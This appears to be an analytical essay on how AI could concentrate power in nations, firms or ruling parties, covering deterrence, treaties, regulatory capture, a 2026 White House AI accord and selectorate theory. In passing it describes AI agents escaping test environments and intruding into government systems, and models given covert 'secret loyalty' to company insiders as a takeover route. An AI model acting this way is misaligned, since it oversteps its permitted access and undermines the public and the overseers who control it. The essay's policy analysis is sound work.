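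Amodei's coalition closely resembles the actor that Davidson thinks most likely to outgrow the world. It would have more than half of world output, a shared ideology and a policy of denying technology to outsiders. Its members would see it as a safeguard against domination, but a Chinese planner would see it as the threat that the third premise describes. Amodei tries to answer this worry with the hope that the whole world will eventually join. Whether that succeeds depends on how much China would have to give up to get in.

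Smaller members also have reason to worry about the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output and would account for nearly half the output of a coalition that produced just over half of the world's. If its AI lead raised that share, it could one day outgrow its allies as the coalition had outgrown everyone else. Amodei says each member would retain full authority over its own affairs, but that wouldn't prevent this.

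### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a safeguard that doesn't require anyone to stay ahead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to build superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, rivals could use cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training depends on.

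The threat works only if a rival can see the project, reach it and damage it badly enough in time, and is willing to risk retaliation. Rendall and colleagues doubt several of these conditions. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Bombing might, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see AI rapidly improving itself in a rival's data centres.

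By then it might have very little time. Faster AI progress strengthens the motive for sabotage but shortens the period in which it could still work. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful task is to make those threats stabilising. That is a reasonable case for clear red lines and channels of communication, but it doesn't show that the threats would succeed.

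### Agreeing not to build it

A treaty could achieve the same restraint without the threats, though sceptics assume that survival-minded states would never keep one. An example from Katzke and Futerman seems to support the sceptics. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control, with catastrophic results. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as catastrophe, so it builds. A treaty would reverse that decision if it brought the chance of China building one below 10%.

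They model the general problem as a trust dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to race should race too, because 1 is better than 0, but a country that expects restraint should hold back, because 10 is better than 2. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). With these payoffs, even slight confidence in the rival is enough to make restraint the better choice, as long as *p* is above 1/9.

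This result depends on valuing a solo victory at only 2. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rate a solo victory so low because the winner would first have to avoid a war, then keep control of the system, and then protect its own democracy from the people who ran the project. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

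The other difficulty is verification, which in 2026 looks harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, but the companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public. An inspector would have to tell which of a company's training runs were for its next product and which were for something a treaty forbids.

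### Whether a nation is one actor

Critics of Amodei's plan object that authoritarianism concerns how a government treats its own people. A government can repress them and leave its neighbours alone, so anyone assessing a foreign threat should ask whether a state is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. Amodei also wants democracies to lead because AI could make autocracy permanent. But their lead wouldn't free an autocracy's citizens unless the democracies used it against that government.

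Even a democracy's lead in AI can endanger its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman observe that an AI able to overpower foreign armies could also overpower domestic opponents. The few people controlling it, whether at a company, in a government project or in part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and a coup would be much more likely to succeed. Racing increases this danger because it requires speed and secrecy and leaves little room for public oversight.

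This creates a problem for their own model. They count the loss of democracy as a harm to "the state", which helps explain why winning alone is worth only 2. But the harm falls on the public, while the person who ends up in control might value the same outcome at 20. If that person also decides whether to race, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty that suits both nations may not suit the people who have to sign it.

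Private wealth can also divide a country's interests. Sitaraman (2026), in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, argues that concentrated wealth corrupts a democracy's foreign policy as well as its domestic politics. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, make a similar case about Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies control satellites, cloud computing and other infrastructure. Sitaraman also describes the G7 summit of June 2026, where the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump and Amodei sat beside President Macron. The seating shows access but doesn't prove influence. Still, a chief executive can easily present a company's interest as the nation's. Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg's call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which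 would also benefit Meta.

The recent history of chip controls is better evidence, because it concerns an actual decision. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article based on CNN's reporting, describes an administration divided over foreign sales of Nvidia's chips, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenging Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the Situation Room. Two weeks after the new rule appeared, Rhodium Group wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* that American policy could still turn toward either making deals with China or enforcing the controls, though it thought a middle path more likely than either. Nobody could have predicted this policy from "the American interest" alone, because the outcome also depended on which officials won the argument.

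Defenders of the nation as a unit can reasonably reply that rivals face a country's combined force whoever directs it. A drone swarm is equally dangerous to Taiwan whether the Politburo, a single leader or a faction of generals sent it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise treat a rival's powerful AI as a threat to survival even if the rival keeps it under control. Outsiders may not be able to see a power struggle inside another country, so a cautious defence ministry has to prepare for what that country could do.

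That justifies using nations to assess a military threat, at least where a government can command everything its companies have built. It works less well for assessing the threat of one nation outgrowing the world, because a country whose companies sell their best technology abroad has little combined economic force. Treating the nation as the actor also doesn't show how to stop the threat. Deterrence and treaties work by changing a decision, and the person making it may not share the nation's interests. The prospect of ruined data centres might restrain a government that answers to voters but not a leader who expects to go to prison if he loses office.

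## Firms as the actor

Any government that wants to win an AI race, or call one off, has to deal with the companies that build the models. Threat models that treat the firm as the actor describe what could happen if those companies stopped answering to the government. They often conflate three claims: that a firm dominates its market, that it captures the government meant to regulate it, and that it becomes strong enough to defy or replace the state.

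A firm can have market dominance, political influence or military power without having the other two. ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, yet the Dutch government has kept it from selling any to China. No barber dominates the market, but barbers in American states have obtained licensing rules that keep newcomers out. A company whose AI could defeat an army would not need to lobby anyone.

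The claims also need different evidence. The evidence for dominance is market shares that stay high for years, prices that rivals can't undercut and new entrants that fail. Showing capture requires finding a decision that came out differently because of what the company did. Showing defiance requires a refusal that the state badly wanted to overcome and couldn't. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 doesn't qualify, because the government could still punish the company and look for other suppliers.

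### Dominating the market

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI mostly strengthens companies that were already dominant. Since about 2012, developers have improved models largely by using more data and computing power, which Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had in abundance. By early 2025 the leading newcomers depended on these incumbents, OpenAI on Microsoft's backing and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's, although the market had looked open to newcomers two years earlier. Cloud providers benefit whichever model succeeds, because the models run on their machines.

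Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, describe another way AI could concentrate power in firms. Anyone can copy information for almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A newspaper that spends a year on an investigation therefore earns little from it, while a company with enough capital and computing power to exploit everyone's information at once can earn a great deal. AI widens this gap by making such exploitation cheaper. They see no natural limit to this, because each merger makes the combined company more powerful than its parts were separately. They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively over who may train AI on their work.

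Cheap copying hurts AI companies too. Vincent and colleagues observe that labs train on the output of their rivals' best models, so a leader has trouble stopping others from copying what it paid to develop. This may be partly why no developer dominates yet. In July 2026, the concentration of frontier model use, measured by firm, was still well below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

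AI Now also thought the industry was a bubble. It cited Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation in a year when the company burned through $5.6 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). The forecast of imminent trouble looks wrong so far, though a bubble would also produce very high valuations. AI Now's argument about power doesn't depend on the forecast, because AI Now holds that AI shifts power towards whoever deploys it even when the technology works poorly.

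Antitrust law is governments' established remedy for dominant firms, but it is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search while the case was under way.

Market dominance alone would not be extreme power concentration as long as a legislature can still tax the monopolist, regulate it or break it up. To gain that much power, the company would have to influence the legislature or become able to ignore it.

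### Capturing the regulator

The economist George Stigler wrote the classic statement of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and brings ten companies $100 million each. No household will spend a day fighting over $10, but each company can profitably spend millions to keep the rule. Stigler expected industries to seek subsidies, price-fixing and, above all, barriers to new competitors.

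An industry may also want no rules at all, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when the industry succeeds. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), he and the historian David Moss require more evidence than most accusers offer, showing both that policy moved from the public interest towards the industry's and that the industry intended and caused the shift. Without evidence that the industry did so, an official who sincerely agrees with a company looks the same as one who has been captured.

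Most of the evidence on AI falls short of that standard. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly about corrosive outcomes, meaning weak regulation or none. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy such as lobbying, ten named influence over academics, and nine named control of information. Seven each named officials' deference to high-status people in the industry and influence over the media. These figures show which channels experts find plausible, but not how often any channel changed a law.

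Lobbying records measure effort better than success. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and nearly 650 in 2024. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. But the organisations lobbying on AI included hospitals, universities and film studios, and they wanted different things.

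A European case comes closer to proof. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the AI Act, and that the draft the European Parliament then approved didn't treat them that way. This fits the pattern Carpenter and Moss ask for, since the company wanted a change, worked for it and apparently got it. But OpenAI didn't control the final law, which the EU adopted in 2024 with separate duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

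AI Now describes capture on a larger scale. It says companies use the prospect of a race with China to win subsidies and escape scrutiny, and present regulation as the enemy of innovation. Its main example of the result is DOGE, the office through which Elon Musk cut federal agencies in 2025. AI Now says DOGE used efficiency as a pretext for taking apart the government and raiding citizens' data. But DOGE is an awkward example of a firm capturing a state, because Musk was working for a president who wanted the cuts and could end his role at any time. An analyst could just as well say that the president was using Musk.

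### The White House accord

A better test is the accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It concerns rules for the signatories' own companies, and reporters have traced who wrote it.

The signatories were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. The document is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Its official name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of any kind.

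*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

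So the company monitors itself, pays an outsider to inspect the monitoring and sends the results to its own directors. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. An independent board committee may be a check at some companies, but it is a weaker one at Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI), where Zuckerberg and Musk hold enough votes to decide who sits on the board.

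Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, and on 4 October he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no statutory authority or budget. One of the four, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission and has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The commission has its own legal powers, so the investigation may constrain the companies more than the accord does.

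Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public records on 30 indicators, based on the eight commitments the companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 52% overall and only 17% for protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model). Some of the low scores may be due to companies having good security that they don't describe publicly. But a promise can't reassure the public much if outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it.

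Whether the accord shows capture depends on what would have happened without the companies' influence. They clearly had a lot of influence over the text. Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the document, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The public wanted more than the accord gave it. In a September poll cited in the same article, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

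But Trump might have chosen self-regulation even without the industry's donations, because he seems to see AI as a contest between nations. In May he called off a signing event for an executive order on AI because he disliked the draft and feared losing America's lead over China, according to Newsday. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that on the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Congress was also deadlocked. So there is good evidence that the industry wrote the terms, but much weaker evidence that it prevented stricter ones.

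The companies don't all want the same thing, either. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Amodei signed, though three months earlier he had asked for much more. He wanted compulsory third-party testing of models above a threshold of computing power, with government authority to block the release of any model that failed. Stigler would have been suspicious of an established company asking for regulation, because the cost of compliance can keep competitors out. The threshold would spare small developers, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with Anthropic. But the proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own releases, which a company seeking only protection from rivals would be unlikely to want.

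The accord leaves the companies to check themselves, and they are also preparing to write the standards. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. Carpenter and Moss's test will be easier to apply to this body, because its rules can be compared with those governments later adopt or drop.

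### Becoming stronger than the state

Even when a company has captured a government, the government still controls the army. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how a company might stop needing the government's cooperation. Cotra starts from the premise that people will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already use AI to find and repair weaknesses that other people's AI could exploit. Auditors may need it to detect fraud too fast and subtle for them to follow, and armies may need it to fight other armies' AI.

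This is tolerable while several companies sell AI of about the same quality. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. She worries that once AI does the research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability.

The earlier example, in which a three-month lead gave a nearly 13-fold advantage, probably overstates the effect because it assumes that chip supply speeds up along with research. If algorithms and post-training methods (which together now improve about 9-fold a year) improved three times faster while computing power kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the advantage would be 4.5^(1/4) × 9^(3/4), or about 7.6 times. Even that lead could leave everyone else's defensive AI outmatched, though nobody knows how large a gap that would take.

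From there, Cotra sees two ways the company could become dangerous. In one, it sells its AI to the government, and the police and the military come to rely on it because no other system is good enough. If the company had trained the AI to put its chief executive's orders above the chain of command, the result would resemble a government staffed entirely by foreign double agents.

Alternatively, the company could keep its best model to itself. It would have a huge workforce that nobody else could hire, and Cotra thinks it could plausibly use this workforce to develop weapons that threaten the US military. This seems harder to me than selling AI to the government, which wouldn't raise alarm because the government would be asking for it. The company would have to build the weapons as well as design them, and a cloud-software company that started ordering explosives and drone parts would attract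 attention.

Both routes depend on how fast AI improves once it does AI research itself. If progress speeds up only modestly, rivals will stay close enough for the government to switch suppliers. Leaks and copying would also narrow the gap, although a company that never releases its best model gives rivals no outputs to train on.

### Open sale and obedience to the law

Cotra has two doubts about the obvious safeguard, which is to keep several companies level with one another. A close race leaves developers less time to make their systems safe, which raises the chance that AI escapes human control, and no regulator could engineer an exact tie. She proposes two other rules.

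Under her first rule, a company that uses a model internally would have to offer it for sale to anyone. The government and the company's rivals could then buy AI as good as the company's own, and the public would find out what the best systems can do. The rule would directly reduce the advantage a company gains from secrecy, and no official would have to judge whether the company has become too powerful.

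Cotra's rule creates a serious problem, however, when a model is dangerous. Rugaber and colleagues report that, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Under the rule, OpenAI would have had to either sell that model or stop using it in-house. Stopping might be wise if the danger is that the model acts on its own. But if the danger is that customers would misuse it, say by designing a pathogen, the company would have to give up a useful research tool or sell it to people who might do that. A regulator could allow sales only to vetted buyers, but someone would then have to choose the buyers.

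Access also doesn't guarantee equality, because a company could offer its best model at a very high price, or keep most of its chips for itself and run a million copies while its customers share a few thousand. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover price and computing capacity too, and a regulator enforcing those terms would be running a large part of the business.

Cotra's second rule is that companies train their models to obey the law and not the company. If the chief executive asked for help with an illegal seizure of power, the AI would refuse. A few insiders might try to give a model a "secret loyalty" by training it to serve them covertly, so the company would also need internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to alter the training unnoticed.

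This rule addresses the double-agent problem, which open sale doesn't, because every customer would buy the same disloyal model. But the rule is vulnerable to capture. A company that can influence legislation has less need for AI that breaks the law, and a law-abiding model would still help it lobby. A company could also grow enormously powerful without doing anything illegal.

Cotra stresses that both rules need a third party to check compliance, since a company could otherwise lie about which models it uses or how it trained them. The White House accord provides for an external auditor, but none of its four layers requires a company to offer its internal models to anyone, and "alignment" as the accord uses it need not mean obedience to the law. A model that did exactly what the company's chief executive wanted might pass an audit of whether the company's controls work as the company intends.

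### A company with an army

The East India Company is the obvious precedent, because at different times it fitted all three claims about firms. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600. In the 1690s a parliamentary inquiry found that it had been bribing politicians to protect its charter. After its troops won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, it took over the government of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there, and the taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. By 1803 it had an army of about 200,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019).

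Parliament was able to intervene when the company ran out of money. In 1773 it lent the company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which capped dividends until the loan was repaid, put a governor-general and council in charge in Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence on Indian affairs. This arrangement worked badly, and in 1783 the politician Charles James Fox tried to put the whole company under commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, King George III made it known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. The next year Pitt's India Act set up a government Board of Control over the company's political and military affairs, but the company kept its trade and the right to make most appointments.

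Parliament took the rest in stages, often when the charter came up for renewal. It ended the monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the company's remaining commercial business in 1833. The Crown did not take over the company's territory and troops until 1858, after much of its Bengal army had rebelled. Even then, thousands of the company's European soldiers protested at being transferred without their consent, and many left the service.

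Britain managed this because the company always depended on the British state. The charter expired unless Parliament renewed it, the Royal Navy protected the company's ships, and the directors lived in London, where the government could arrest them. The company's army was on the other side of the world, too far away to pose much threat to Westminster. An AI company would share some of these weaknesses, since its executives and many of its data centres are within reach of the police. But it has no charter that expires, so a legislature never has to decide by a set date whether the company has grown too strong. Britain also took 93 years from the grant of Bengal's taxes to the takeover of the army, far longer than anyone would have in Cotra's scenario.

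The people of Bengal had none of Parliament's powers over the East India Company. For them, the company did replace the state, and they still had no vote after control passed to the British Crown. An AI company might likewise overpower a small country that depends on its services long before it could challenge the United States. A threat model in which a company overpowers the state therefore needs to specify which state.

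### Whether governments would step in

The main objection to treating the firm as the dangerous actor is that a government could see a firm growing too strong and stop it. Governments control the police and the courts, and they can cut off electricity to a data centre, block chip purchases, arrest executives or take over the company. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the executive branch deciding what the models are trained to value and when companies may release them. A company that tried to build a private arsenal would presumably be nationalised sooner.

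These powers may not help a government that depends on the company. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that it couldn't cancel most of them, because they were critical to the Defense Department and NASA. Neither man carried out his threat, since each side needed the other. Cotra fears a relationship in which the government needs the company but the company doesn't need the government. For example, a minister would hesitate to send the police to the offices of a company whose AI ran the country's air defence.

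A government might also notice too late, because most of what it learns about unreleased models comes from the companies. Newsday reports that the executive order Trump eventually signed created a voluntary process for labs to share their most advanced cyber models with the government. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months. If AI made research ten times faster, developers could make two and a half years of progress at today's rate between these reports.

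The hacking incidents of 2026 show more directly what governments can see. Görgen describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. OpenAI learned in August that another agent had broken into the portal of Australia's Medicare system, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, and then only through a public mailbox. None of these incidents was a bid for power, but if two governments had to learn from outsiders that AI had entered their systems, they would probably find it even harder to detect a company deliberately hiding a capability.

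A government's warning time therefore matters more than its force. The objection looks strong to me if governments have a few years' notice, at least for the United States and China, because neither would knowingly let a company become its military equal. It looks much weaker if they have only a few months. The US government also has a motive to wait, because it regards these companies as its advantage over China. The Super Intelligence Force's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and an official with that job will be reluctant to cripple the leading American company.

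A government could nationalise a threatening AI company instead of crippling it. The government would take over the chips, models and staff, and the company would no longer be a danger to the state. The AI would be just as powerful as before, but whoever runs the government would control it.

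## Ruling parties and governments as the actor

Nationalising an AI company gives its models to the state, which is a set of lasting institutions such as ministries, courts, police and an army. The government is the group of people who currently run those institutions. A ruling party is the organisation those people come from, and in a one-party state the party can replace them. The ruling coalition includes only the people whose cooperation the leader needs.

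The relationship between ruling party and government varies by country. The Republican Party helped elect President Trump, but its national committee can't give orders to the Treasury. In China, the Communist Party directs the government. It has committees inside ministries, courts and large companies, and the People's Liberation Army answers to the party before the state. The party has about 100 million members, but its Politburo Standing Committee has seven, and most ordinary members have no more say over AI policy than non-members.

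"China" and "the Chinese Communist Party" refer to different threats. Someone who fears China worries about what its army and economy could do to Taiwan, India or the United States. That threat could outlast the party, because a new government in Beijing would inherit the army and its drones. Someone who fears the party worries first about Chinese citizens, especially those the party already treats worst, such as the Uyghurs of Xinjiang. Export controls that keep Chinese models a year behind American ones may protect foreigners, but the police in Chengdu only need better AI than local dissidents have.

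The party's interests can also conflict with the country's. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. Ma then disappeared from public view for about three months. The regulators had genuine worries about Ant's lending, but a government that cared only about national strength in technology would have had good reason to treat Ma more gently.

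### Whose support a leader needs

Selectorate theory explains how a government treats its public by how many people can remove its leader. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as voters in a democracy or party members in a one-party state. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

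A leader can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to supporters. Suppose the leader has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If the leader needs 10 supporters, each could get $100 in cash instead and would prefer it. If the leader needs 100, each could get only $10 and would prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each supporter. In this example, where nobody acts out of kindness or cruelty, the public does well only when the leader needs too many supporters to bribe.

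The ratio W/S determines how loyal those supporters are. A supporter who helps a challenger win can't be sure of a place in the new coalition, because the challenger can choose other people from the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put the chance of a place at W/S.

A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Suppose each supporter receives *g* dollars a year and values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's. Staying loyal is worth 10*g* in total. Defecting brings a one-off bribe *b*, plus a W/S chance of the later payments, which are worth 9*g*. The supporter will defect only if

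b > g × (10 − 9W/S)

If a leader has 10 supporters, a challenger's bribe to each must be more than 5.5 times the leader's yearly payment when the selectorate is 20 people, and more than 9.9 times when it is 1,000. A challenger with $1,000 can offer 10 people at most $100 each, so the leader can keep them loyal with about $18 each in the first case and $10 in the second. If the leader also has $1,000, the larger selectorate leaves him about $900 to spend as he likes. This is one reason a dictator might want a huge party with a tiny leadership.

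If AI does the work of officials and police, the number of supporters a leader needs (W) could fall while the number of people eligible to be supporters (S) stays the same. Selectorate theory predicts that the leader would then treat the public worse and that the few remaining supporters would be more loyal. Citizens could still revolt, and *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and become more autocratic when insiders are. Surveillance that made revolt hopeless would remove that reason to liberalise.

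Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that a government's source of income partly determines whether its leaders respond to the threat of revolution by improving public services or by restricting freedoms, such as assembly, that help people organise. Governments with oil or foreign aid can restrict these freedoms and keep their income, because it doesn't depend on citizens' work. Taxes on automated companies could have the same effect.

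### How autocrats fall

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), distinguishes two problems that every dictator faces: controlling the people excluded from power, and sharing power with the allies who help control them. No independent court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and either side may turn to violence.

Svolik counted 316 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths, elections and orderly successions. Of the 303 whose fall he could establish the cause of, insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

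A threat model that treats a regime as a single actor leaves out internal conflict, which has ended most regimes. But internal conflict and popular uprisings overlap more than separate counts suggest. Svolik's example of an uprising is Romania in 1989, where Nicolae Ceauşescu fell because the army stopped using force against the crowds. A regime whose weapons needed no soldiers might have survived the same protests.

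Relying on soldiers is dangerous for a dictator even when they obey. Svolik points out that an army strong enough to crush the opposition can also overthrow the regime, so it can demand money and influence in return for its help. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small for this reason. AI could let a party repress the public without giving generals that leverage.

A party can also use AI to watch its own officials. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, notes that software could flag a change in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. One of his examples is China's Zero Trust system. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that it had caught 8,721 officials in trials since 2012, but that several local governments had switched it off, so local officials evidently still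 had some power to resist.

Rules for sharing power help only while somebody can enforce them. Svolik argues that China's collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because rival factions were evenly balanced, but didn't constrain Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping because their followings were too large. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022. A committee set up to control a party's AI would also need somebody able to enforce its rules, and it couldn't constrain a leader who didn't need his allies.

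### AI and control of the public

The best-known evidence that AI helps a regime control its population concerns facial recognition in China before large language models were widely used. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They compared these with purchases from facial-recognition companies by police and other security agencies, which they identified among nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

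Beraja and colleagues found that unrest led Chinese security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation, its agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more in the next quarter. Prefectures with more unrest might have bought more anyway, so the researchers also estimated the effect using changes in unrest caused by the weather. Rain and thunder affect whether people protest, particularly when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but shouldn't otherwise change what the agencies buy. These estimates were larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

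It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that buy the most police AI also have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places with more and less police AI. A one-standard-deviation larger stock of police AI cut the weather's effect by a quarter. When the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half, although cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because well-run places had both more AI and less unrest.

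This is decent evidence that the technology suppressed some protests, but the main estimate, a one-quarter reduction, is imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version of the analysis, and at the 5% level after accounting for population. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

Two of their other findings suggest how a regime might entrench itself. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks. Companies that won security contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including commercial products, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression therefore helped fund better AI, which other governments could then buy.

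Later writers are more sceptical. The Peace Research Institute Oslo essay *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* cites the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded rising public dissent even as digital control has deepened. This is compatible with the work of Beraja and colleagues, who estimated how much unrest AI prevented, not whether the total would fall. Total unrest could still rise if grievances over unpaid wages and unfinished homes grew faster than the police's ability to suppress them. But the rising count makes it hard to conclude that surveillance has made protest impossible.

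*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) explains why prediction may never give a regime the security it wants. Any system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for acting. A low threshold catches innocent people and makes new enemies, while a high one misses real opponents. Suppose a city of 10 million has 1,000 people organising protests. A system that flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else will flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. A higher threshold might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss 300 organisers. The article describes China as swinging between tightening and abrupt loosening.

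This difficulty would shrink if AI could read the messages of all 100,000 people and discard most of the false alarms, which would once have required a great many analysts. But citizens have AI too, and *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that it helps activists organise and makes corruption harder for autocrats to hide. Which side gains more will depend partly on whether the regime controls the models its citizens can use.

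### An AI-enabled presidency

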